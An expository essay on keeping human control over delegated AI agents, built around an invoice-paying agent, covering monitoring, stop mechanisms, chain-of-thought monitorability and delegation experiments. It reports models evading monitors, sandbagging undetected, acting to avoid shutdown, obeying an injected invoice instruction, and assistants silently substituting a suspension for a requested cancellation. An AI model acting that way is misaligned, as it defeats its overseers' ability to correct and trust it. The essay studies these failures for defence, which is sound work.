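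A system may have stated operating limits. Car engineers call these the operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain types of road and weather. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to moral limits, using the example of a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon but ought to use on nails. The limits have to be specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* rejects "indoor operation" as too broad for a robot because it doesn't specify the tools, the loads or how close people will be.

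Some limits only describe where a system has performed well, while others physically or technically constrain it. An agent described as "Reads typed invoices in German and English" may still try to read a handwritten one in Polish. A 500-euro cap enforced by the bank holds however badly the agent misreads an invoice. Enforced limits are the most dependable way to make a system predictable, because the clerk can rely on them without knowing anything about the model. But they only cover what somebody thought to restrict, and the cap didn't stop the agent in the example because each of its 110 forged invoices was below 500 euros.

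The fourth property is behaving acceptably in unfamiliar conditions. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue for assessing AI products, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) assess reliability in standard cases separately from robustness, because small disturbances can cause serious errors. For example, a self-driving car may fail to detect a pedestrian because of noise in the camera image. They also have a separate assessment of whether a system estimates its own uncertainty, which could help with the single case. If an agent reliably flagged the invoices it was unsure about, the clerk would know which ones to check.

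None of these properties is permanent. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that nobody can precisely predict how a learning system will behave over time in an open environment, because both the system and its surroundings change.

### Why explanations do not provide foresight

Suppose the agent pays a supplier twice, and the clerk learns that it treated the second copy of an invoice as new because the supplier had added a hyphen to the invoice number. Even if that explanation is accurate, she had no reason before the error to single out hyphens from the thousands of details that might have mattered, and the next error may depend on a different detail.

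Explanations are still useful for choosing a remedy. Herrmann describes a self-parking car that is about to roll over the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver can take over, but she should also know the cause. If a camera is dirty, she can clean it, but if the car was never designed to recognise such areas, she should expect the same mistake at every tree.

An explanation helps people predict what a system will do only if it applies to new cases. The wholesaler could test this by showing its clerk some of the agent's explanations and then asking her to predict what the agent will do with new invoices. If she predicts no better than a colleague who has seen no explanations, they haven't helped her supervise the agent.

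### What monitoring needs

For each condition an operator monitors, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for five things: the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person with authority to resolve the problem. The wholesaler might assume that suppliers rarely change their bank details. Software could count payments to new accounts every minute, and if there were more than three in ten minutes, the clerk on duty would have to pause the agent within two minutes.

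The threshold depends on how often the alarm misses a problem and how often it goes off when there isn't one. At 10 payments a minute, the agent makes about 5,000 in a working day. Suppose 5 are wrong, and the alarm flags 80 per cent of wrong payments and 2 per cent of correct ones. It then catches 4 of the 5 wrong payments and also flags about 100 correct ones. If the clerk spends 6 minutes on each alert, she needs more than ten hours to check a day's alerts, so she will probably start to skim. Flagging only 0.2 per cent of correct payments would leave about 14 alerts, which would take her less than an hour and a half, but a less sensitive alarm usually misses more real problems.

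Alarms for single events can also miss a gradual decline. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists repeated replanning, longer task times and more frequent interventions as signs that a robot's safety margins are shrinking. For the invoice agent, a similar sign might be a growing number of second attempts to match an invoice with an order. The monitor itself can fail, for example by showing old data or going offline, so its designers need to decide in advance what the agent does when that happens. The safer default for the invoice agent is to stop sending payments.

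To stop a bad payment, the clerk needs live information about what the agent is doing and which payments are waiting. To find out later what went wrong, an investigator needs a log of the software version, the information the agent had, the actions it proposed and carried out, and who authorised them, with times from synchronised clocks. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also record relevant human decisions about design, policy and use. Otherwise the log may show that the agent paid 110 forgeries but not that a manager had switched off the check on new accounts to save time.

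Someone also has to be able to act on the information. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from Flemisch and other researchers that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability. Ability includes having enough time to act. If a car warns its driver only at the last second, she has formal authority over the steering wheel but no real chance to use it. The wholesaler's clerk would be in the same position if her screen showed payments only after they had been released.

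### Designing ways to intervene

Even a well-informed person needs suitable controls. Truck drivers, for instance, sometimes switch off the emergency brake assistant near motorway entrances, where merging cars can trigger unwanted braking. They occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time and signals when it is active again.

Herrmann calls a full set of such controls an intervention interface and orders the possible interventions into six levels, according to the mental effort they take. For the invoice agent, these might be:

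1. Holding a payment until the goods arrive.
2. Correcting the amount of one payment.
3. Relaxing a rule for one invoice.
4. Raising a threshold to see what the agent does differently.
5. Changing how the agent treats one supplier's invoices next month.
6. Delaying several payments that depend on one another.

The interface should always show whether the person or the system is in control, and let her undo an intervention and record why she made it. These requirements are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan actions, and reports that nobody has yet systematically designed a complete intervention interface or derived the requirements from empirical studies. He adds that many employees will reject a system's result only if their organisation backs them. For example, a clerk whose manager complains about every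 late payment is unlikely to press a "hold" button.

### Making a stop easier

Designers can reduce how much depends on the clerk by limiting the agent's permissions. For high-stakes work, *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends granting access only when a task needs it and withdrawing it when the task ends. This helps against the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its valid credentials. For example, a fraudster might hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to change a supplier's bank details, but an agent without permission to edit those details could not carry it out.

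Another way is to ask for confirmation before irreversible steps. Designers should keep these requests rare, because a clerk who has to confirm everything will soon approve them without checking. A third way is to save checkpoints, which are records of the system's state when everything was in order. If the agent corrupts the wholesaler's books, the clerk can restore them from the last checkpoint, but she must then re-enter any payments made since, or the books will list paid invoices as unpaid.

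Stops can also come in stages, which helps when an abrupt halt would do harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* matches the response to the danger. A robot might slow down or look again when it is slightly unsure, and set down its load or retreat when it loses a sensor it needs. The invoice agent could first lower its payment limit, then accept no new invoices while it finishes a half-sent batch, and finally lose its access. If the batch itself is fraudulent, the clerk needs to be able to skip the middle stage. Resuming needs as much care as stopping, so the survey would allow it only after someone has resolved the problem and renewed the system's authority to act.

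A stop must also reach every copy of the system and every other system it has passed work to. Suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent to read scanned invoices, and the second asks a third to convert currencies. The wholesaler may have no contract with the third agent's supplier and no way to observe that agent directly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that each agent monitor the one it delegated to and pass a signed report up the chain, which works only if every agent monitors well. It also suggests that an agent should pass on only the permissions a subtask needs, and that revoking access should invalidate credentials along the whole chain. If the invoice agent instead lent its bank credentials to a helper with a separate login, the helper might still be able to make payments after the agent's own login was revoked.

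In some tests, AI models have acted to avoid being shut down, so the final way to stop a system should work without its cooperation. At the wholesaler, the clerk should be able to block payments at the bank instead of having to ask the agent to stop.

Companies need to rehearse all this. In a drill, they can discover that the only person with the bank password is on holiday, or that a scheduled task restarts the agent at midnight. They can also replace the guessed 4, 6 and 1 minutes with measured times, though a clerk who knows about the drill in advance will probably be faster than one who doesn't.

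### Written reasoning as a window on behaviour

Bank records show what an agent has done, but a supervisor would like to know what it is about to do. The supervisor can partly see this with many current agents, because they run on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by more than 40 researchers, including staff of rival AI companies, argues for monitoring models' chain of thought. It describes a monitor as an automated system that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious passages, so that someone can block or review the action. The paper cites experiments in which models stated their misbehaviour openly. One model wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that caught this sentence in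 the invoice agent's reasoning could hold the payment before it went out, which would shorten the first step of the time budget to almost nothing.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning might be informative. The first is necessity. Most current models are Transformers, neural networks that pass information upwards through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer again only if the model writes it down and reads it back, so any long enough series of steps that depend on one another must pass through the text. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write down reasoning they could have done without writing, because they have learned to.

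Monitoring gives stronger assurance when a model needs its chain of thought to complete a task, but it can still miss harmful behavior. The model might use words in ways people cannot decode, or write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part within its layers. Some harmful actions, such as paying a forged invoice, also take very little reasoning. The title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) challenges the argument from necessity.

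A model's propensity to reveal its reasoning in text can disappear when its training changes. If developers reward reasoning that looks harmless, the text may become a less faithful guide to how the model reaches its decisions. Korbak and colleagues think even indirect pressure might have this effect. Training a model to give pleasant final answers, for example, could also change its reasoning, because the same parts of the network produce both. They advise developers to measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train and release models, though they accept that a training method that made a model much safer could justify a small loss of monitorability.

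Chain-of-thought monitorability is difficult to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model score legibility, or whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, or whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer. These scores are easy to produce, but even clear and complete reasoning might not be what determined the model's action. A more direct test is to let agents misbehave in a simulated environment and count how often a monitor catches them. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) adds that developers must find out what harm a model could do without writing any reasoning. It concludes that significant advances are necessary before this kind of monitoring can support a robust safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to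 use.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company's more detailed system card reports significantly lower scores at most output lengths. In these tests, monitorability means the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves, according to a passage from the card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*.

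Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast reports that the measured score rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent. When OpenAI's testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. The testers found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests the risk may mostly apply to tasks that take less reasoning.

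OpenAI stresses that these findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra is otherwise better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. Astra may misbehave less, but a monitor that relies on written reasoning would also raise fewer flags if the model wrote down less of what it was doing. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two models were equally monitorable. In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI notes that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be considered together with the limits of monitoring.

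The cause of the decrease is not settled. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before writing the next piece of text and can therefore do more without writing anything down. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether looping is responsible for the decrease by varying the number of loops in one model family and comparing other looped models with ordinary ones of similar size.

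*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its current job within a year. That may be too pessimistic, because developers can still choose architectures and training methods that keep reasoning readable. But a company that buys an agent doesn't control those choices. The wholesaler can pause when the chain of thought contains a warning, but it should not lift the 15-minute hold just because no warning appears.

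### What bench tests can show about use

Bench tests, run before a system goes into service, are good for checking mechanisms. Engineers can cut the network connection while the system is stopping, feed it false sensor readings or send it contradictory instructions, and record whether it still reaches a safe state and how long it takes. The wholesaler can test in an afternoon whether revoking access cancels the waiting payments.

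Tests can also reveal when a system completes a task in an unacceptable way. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sorts results by whether the system completed the task and whether it did so without an unacceptable violation. Suppose the agent handles 100 test invoices. It settles 90 correctly, settles another 5 correctly but bypasses a required approval, stops and asks for help with 4, and pays 1 forgery. Its completion rate is 95 per cent, but its safe-success rate is 90 per cent. The 4 requests for help are harmless failures, unless the agent asks so often that it saves no work.

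An agent that makes no mistakes in testing may still make them in use. If it makes none on 1,000 test invoices, the wholesaler can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. At 5,000 payments a day, that still allows up to 15 errors daily. This calculation holds only if the test invoices resemble the real ones, and fraudsters will design theirs to be different.

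AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently in use. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its alignment results for Astra. Test scores can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI built some of its safety benchmarks from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and cautions that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use.

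Bench tests don't show whether the clerk will still read the alerts carefully after six quiet months, or whether she will hold a payment when a supplier shouts at her on the phone. Their results also apply only to the configuration the engineers tested. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* accepts targeted retests after minor changes, but says that changing a system's core behaviour or physical authority may require evaluating the whole system again. By the same reasoning, the wholesaler should repeat its tests when the provider replaces the model behind the invoice agent, or when the finance director raises the limit from 500 euros to 5,000.

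## Experiments and surveys on the choice to delegate

The EGE's principle protects people's choice to delegate, but people may not want this choice or use it well. Experimenters study both possibilities by giving people a task, letting them keep it or hand it over, and paying them according to the result. The payments are usually a few dollars, so these experiments reveal more about how people react to a machine than about what a company would do with much more money at stake.

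### What people give up to stay in control

People often keep a decision because they expect to make it better themselves, but they may also value making it for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated these motives in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, using a game in which one player could make a decision herself or delegate it to another player. They first found the terms on which she was indifferent between the two. They then turned the possible payoffs from each option into lotteries with no decision attached, and measured how much each lottery was worth to her. A person interested only in money would value both lotteries equally. Most participants valued the delegation lottery more, which means they had been giving up money to keep the decision.

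The other player was a person, so the result does not depend on any particular machine, but it also does not show how much people would pay to keep a decision rather than give it to a machine. The result may not apply to companies either. In a similar experiment with teams, teams that reached decisions smoothly often placed no measurable value on keeping control of them, while teams that quarrelled placed a very high value on it.

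A little control can make people much more willing to delegate to a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on a statistical model, which they were told was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some participants could adjust its forecasts and others had to accept them unchanged. The first study took place in a university laboratory and the second online.

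| Study | What people could change if they chose the model | Share who chose it | Average change they made, in percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 288 people | Nothing | 32% | None |
| First | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.7 |
| First | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | 5.3 |
| Second, 816 people | Nothing | 47% | None |
| Second | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |
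| Second | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Second | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |

A change of 2 percentiles can only slightly reduce an average error of 17.5, yet the chance to make one attracted almost as many people as the chance to make a change of 10. A desire for accuracy alone can't easily explain this. The participants seem to have wanted some control but cared much less about how much they had.

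That helps companies that want their staff to use a system, but it also means that people's willingness to use a system is a poor measure of their control over it. If the provider of the invoice agent lets the clerk move each payment date by one day, she may accept the agent more readily, but she gains no power to stop a forged invoice.

The EGE wrote its principle for autonomous technologies, but people seem to want much the same control when they rely on each other. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people another person's forecasts instead of an algorithm's. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the other person's from 21 to 41 per cent, and the share choosing the algorithm's from 46 to 69 per cent.

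A third study, with 818 people, tested whether limited control still appealed to people after they had used it and learned how large their errors were. In the second of two rounds, they could choose the model alone, their own forecasts alone, or a mixture. People who adjusted the model by at most 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as the model alone at 18.2. Those who could adjust it freely were off by 20.3, and those who used only their own judgment by 24.5. People chose these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in skill. But people offered the limited adjustment, whether or not they chose it, also did better on average than people offered the unlimited one.

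In this task, limiting intervention improved the results without making people less satisfied. But the participants had no information that the model lacked. The wholesaler's clerk may know that a supplier has gone bankrupt, and a rule that let her change a payment by only 10 per cent would stop her from using that knowledge. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that larger adjustments may help in such cases and recommend repeating the research with professional forecasters.

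### Taking a decision back after a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had earlier found, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), that people often abandon a good system too soon. They ran five studies with 206 to 1,036 participants each. In three, participants played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Some participants first saw how a statistical model had performed, some how a human forecaster had performed, some both and some neither. They then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was somebody else.

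In all four studies that compared people who had seen the model perform with people who had not, those who had seen it were less likely to bet on it. This was a mistake, because the model was better in every study. The human forecasters' errors were larger than the model's by 15 to 29 per cent in the student task and 90 to 97 per cent in the airline task. Across the five studies, the 741 people who saw both the model's and the human's results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of them had seen it outperform the human. In the first study, people would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on their own forecasts.

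People judged the model's errors differently from a human's. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing a human's errors, which were larger, significantly reduced confidence in the human in only one of the four studies. Unrealistic expectations of the model may have contributed to this difference. In the largest study, people with no experience of the model expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 exactly right.

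The effect is not always large. Among people in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63 per cent of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had.

These results suggest that people with the power to take a decision back won't always use it in their own interest. If the invoice agent pays one supplier twice, the wholesaler may return the job to a clerk whose more frequent mistakes bother nobody. Losing confidence quickly can be reasonable, though. People should expect forecasts to miss by a few percentiles, but one forged invoice that gets through may reveal a weakness that every later forger can use. The experiments included no errors of that kind.

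Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people who have not seen an algorithm make mistakes tend to prefer its advice. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. The researchers measured the influence of the advice as

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

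If someone first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes the guess to 152, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.45.

Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. Some read that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' estimates, and others read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only took the average. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Because the advice was so accurate, both groups would have done better to rely on it more.

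The two papers are consistent once we account for what participants had seen and what they were comparing. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had no experience of the model chose it more often than the human. The effect in their own studies weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of between two outside advisers. It also weakened with expertise. National security professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

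A company might therefore trust a new agent too readily, then lose confidence in it too quickly after the first visible error. Its most experienced staff might be the most reluctant throughout. But Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which people still preferred an expert system's arguments after seeing it err. The size of the effects may also have changed, because the algorithms in these papers were averages and simple statistical models. People who use conversational AI every day may expect different things from a machine, so the figures are best treated as historical.

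### Keeping the wrong cases

Someone who rates a machine's ability accurately may still give it the wrong work. Suppose the wholesaler has 80 typed invoices and 20 handwritten ones. The agent reads every typed invoice correctly but only half of the handwritten ones, so working alone it would get 90 right. The clerk reads 80 per cent of each kind correctly, so she would get 80 right.

If the agent takes the typed invoices and the clerk takes the handwritten ones, they get 80 + 16 = 96 right, which is better than either alone. But suppose the clerk finds handwriting tiresome, assumes she is good at typed invoices, and keeps 20 of those instead. She gets 16 right, and the agent gets all 60 of the other typed invoices right and 10 of the handwritten ones. The total is 86, which is less than the 90 the agent would get right alone. To divide the work well, she has to know how her own ability compares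 with the agent's on each kind of invoice.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, found that people delegated badly to an AI because they could not correctly assess their own abilities. People and an AI classified a series of cases, and the AI was better when each worked alone. In one arrangement the person decided which cases to pass to the AI, and in the other the AI decided which to pass to the person. The combination could outperform the AI alone, but only when the AI delegated. The AI benefited even from partners who were poor at the task.

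Aversion to algorithms was not the explanation, because the participants appeared to appreciate the AI's support and tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy when the researchers gave them one. The problem is harder to fix than reluctance, since people who do not know they are misjudging themselves have no reason to change. The later journal version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, reports the same finding.

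These experiments used an earlier generation of AI, so the margin by which it beat people is no guide to current systems. The finding about people's self-knowledge will probably hold for longer. It is a serious problem for the EGE's wording, because it suggests that the machine should sometimes choose how to divide the work. But the wholesaler can use this result and still keep its own choice. The finance director could have the agent pass to a person every invoice it is unsure about, and she could withdraw that rule later. She would still control whether and how to delegate, while the agent sorted the individual invoices. This works only if the agent's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors.

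### Vague instructions and dishonesty

How people delegate can also affect whether they behave honestly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) asked people to report the result of a die roll and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent of those who reported the numbers themselves were honest. Others had a machine report for them, some by writing explicit rules, some by selecting examples for it to learn from, and some by setting only a general goal between accuracy and profit. Fewer than one in five of those who set a goal were honest.

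This is probably because a person giving an explicit rule has to write down the lie, while a person setting a goal can benefit from the lie without asking for it. Requests for cheating increased in this way whether people chose to delegate or had to. In further studies, people instructed either a language model or another person in ordinary language. They did not always ask the model to cheat more than they asked the person to, but the models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Safeguards written for the specific task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

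A finance director who would not tell a clerk to pay the hauliers late might tell an agent to "keep as much cash as possible until the end of the month". If the agent then pays them late, she can say she never asked it to. Requiring the wholesaler to state which payments the agent may delay, and for how long, would make this excuse harder to use. This requirement limits the wholesaler's freedom over how to delegate, but it helps preserve the responsibility on which the EGE based that freedom.

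The die-roll game is a weak substitute for a decision that affects a haulier's income. Nobody in the game loses a month's rent, and participants may have seen a higher number as a harmless way to take money from a research budget. The experiment is good evidence that the form of instruction matters, but it doesn't show how many managers would use a vague goal to harm someone they know.

### Changing an earlier instruction

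People can take a decision back only if the system acts on the new instruction. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested what happens when an AI assistant gives more weight to what a user wanted before than to the new request. In July 2026, 360 American adults each managed a $10,000 investment in a start-up in an online scenario. They and the assistant wrote a letter praising the company to other investors. Another investor in the scenario then withdrew, and every participant chose to withdraw too and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Participants were randomly assigned to six groups, each of which received different scripted replies.

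| How the assistant responded | People in the group | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 60 | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Asked whether the person wanted its view first | 61 | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Objected openly, citing their earlier work together | 57 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 60 | 55% | 0% | 45% |
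| Questioned it by citing the person's own earlier reason | 62 | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 60 | 12% | 75% | 13% |

In the last group, the assistant changed the decision without saying so, although the full letter was on the screen. About as many people sent a letter as in the first group, so a company that counted completed tasks would have seen no problem. Participants also rated this assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that had obeyed.

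Forty-five people, 75 per cent of the group, sent the suspension letter, but the assistant did not necessarily overrule them all, since 34 later said they wanted suspension. Many may have had no firm view, since even in the group with the obedient assistant, 26 of 60 ended up preferring suspension. The clearest failures are the 11 people, 18 per cent of the group, who sent a suspension letter and afterwards still wanted to cancel. Yang asked participants about their intentions only after they had sent the letter, so it is impossible to tell whether the 34 changed their minds before sending it or adjusted their opinion to match what they had done.

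In the groups whose assistant raised questions, everyone who sent a letter sent the right one, but many people sent nothing, even though repeating the request would have produced the cancellation letter immediately. This happened about as often when the assistant asked permission to comment as when it objected outright. Some of these people may have reconsidered for good reasons, and others may just have lost interest in an imaginary investment. In either case, questioning every changed instruction can keep people from following through, so designers should reserve questions for changes that could do serious harm.

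Yang also tested how six real models behaved. Each spent ten rounds discussing whether an executive had been right to remove an employee, then received a request that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an email offering the employee his job back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the requested text in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45, with the other four in between. Five of the models also received the same requests without the earlier conversation and complied all 130 times, so the requests alone do not explain the lower compliance after the conversation.

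When the models complied, 71 of the 197 texts they produced contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies or softer language. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email informing the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out this decision cleanly. In 36, the email announced a pause or delay instead, and in 45 the model withheld the email.

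Yang designed these conversations to create a conflict, so the figures do not show how often one arises in ordinary use, and newer models may behave differently. The results still show a weakness in treating the power to change an instruction as proof of control. For example, the wholesaler's clerk can tell the agent on Monday to pay a supplier early and on Thursday to stop. If the agent has learned that the company values that supplier, it might tell the supplier that there is a "temporary delay", which is not what the clerk decided.

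An earlier instruction should sometimes override a later one, as when people bind themselves in advance. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. He had set that rule himself, whereas the assistants in the experiments inferred what their users would want. A practical safeguard is to let an old instruction override a new one only when the user has explicitly asked for this, and to list such instructions where the user can see and cancel them.

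### What people say they want

Researchers can use surveys to reach more typical groups than they can in laboratory experiments, and to ask about decisions that no experimenter could stage, such as a prison sentence or a dismissal. In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, 84 per cent of respondents thought that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. This shows broad support for some kind of control, but not which decisions people want to keep. Those who agreed may include people who want a human to make every decision about promotion as well as people who only want to know what data the program uses.

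Preferences seem to depend on the kind of decision. Logg and colleagues review older studies in which people relied more on friends than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes. In another study they review, people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. These results too may be out of date, because people who had little experience of such software might have doubted that it could judge a joke at all.

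Surveys of professionals have a different weakness. In a 2009 survey cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, 31 per cent of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms when making predictions about patients. The others may have wanted to keep the decision themselves, or they may have lacked suitable software, training or time. A survey of use can't separate these reasons unless researchers also ask the psychologists what they would do if a good program were available.

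People's survey answers about delegation might not predict their behaviour. In the 2015 studies, most people who had equal confidence in the model and the human bet on the human, so asking about confidence would not have revealed this preference. Experts are not much better at predicting behaviour. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers to forecast the result of one of their experiments, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice, but participants preferred the algorithm's.

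Survey questions also usually leave out what respondents would have to give up to get the option they prefer. A patient may sincerely want a doctor to make her diagnosis and still choose a machine if the doctor has no appointment for six months. To learn how strongly she prefers the doctor, a survey would have to ask her to choose between the doctor in six months and the machine today.

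## Experiments on supervising, overriding and stopping

Once the wholesaler has handed its payments to an agent, the clerk's job is to watch for the few invoices the agent gets wrong and hold them. The EGE's principle assumes she can do this. Psychologists had reasons to doubt that assumption decades before AI agents went on sale.

### Why reliable machines are hard to supervise

Companies often automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, and then rely on the same operators to notice when the automation fails and take over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

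Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators' skill takes longer to fade. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of only monitoring, an experienced operator may control the process like a beginner again. She also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had learned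 by running plants by hand, which the next generation would not have.

A medical study fits this prediction. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using AI in other colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4 per cent after it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

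Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a person cannot verify a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer was installed because it can process more information than a person, and do so faster. The supervisor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and nobody has shown that her judgment is good enough for that. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. It is more feasible when the supervisor has her own source of information. For example, the wholesaler's clerk can telephone a supplier to ask whether its bank details have really changed, which the agent may be unable to do.

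*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments that followed. Complacency means checking a system too rarely. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice from the system. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias both depend largely on attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the monitoring, and it affects experts as well as beginners. So the clerk will probably check the agent less well if she also has to answer the phone, even if she is experienced.

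### How long drivers take to resume control

The experiments closest to an emergency stop involve cars that drive themselves and then ask the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of this, most of them in simulators. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, during which a car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers 90 metres. The averages of individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20.

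*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* reports shorter average take-over times when the situation was urgent and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Drivers were also faster when they had no handheld device and no other visual task, and when they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment. The last finding suggests that experiments may make drivers seem faster than they would be on the road. A participant may face several requests in an hour, whereas the owner of a reliable car may face her first after six months.

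The average takeover time is also the wrong figure for deciding how much warning a car should give. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some drivers take much longer than average, and that these are the ones who crash. Conditions that raise the average time also widen the spread between drivers, which makes them harder to predict. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers who resumed control without any urgency took between roughly 2 and 26 seconds.

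These figures cover only part of the time a stop takes, because a driver who has taken the wheel must still avoid the hazard. Martens and Zhang caution that the meta-analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well they then drove. A driver can grab the wheel within a second and swerve into the next lane. She may also need several seconds to work out what the car was reacting to, particularly if she has been looking at a phone, as the safety driver had before Uber's fatal test-car crash in 2018.

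### Professionals with a biased adviser

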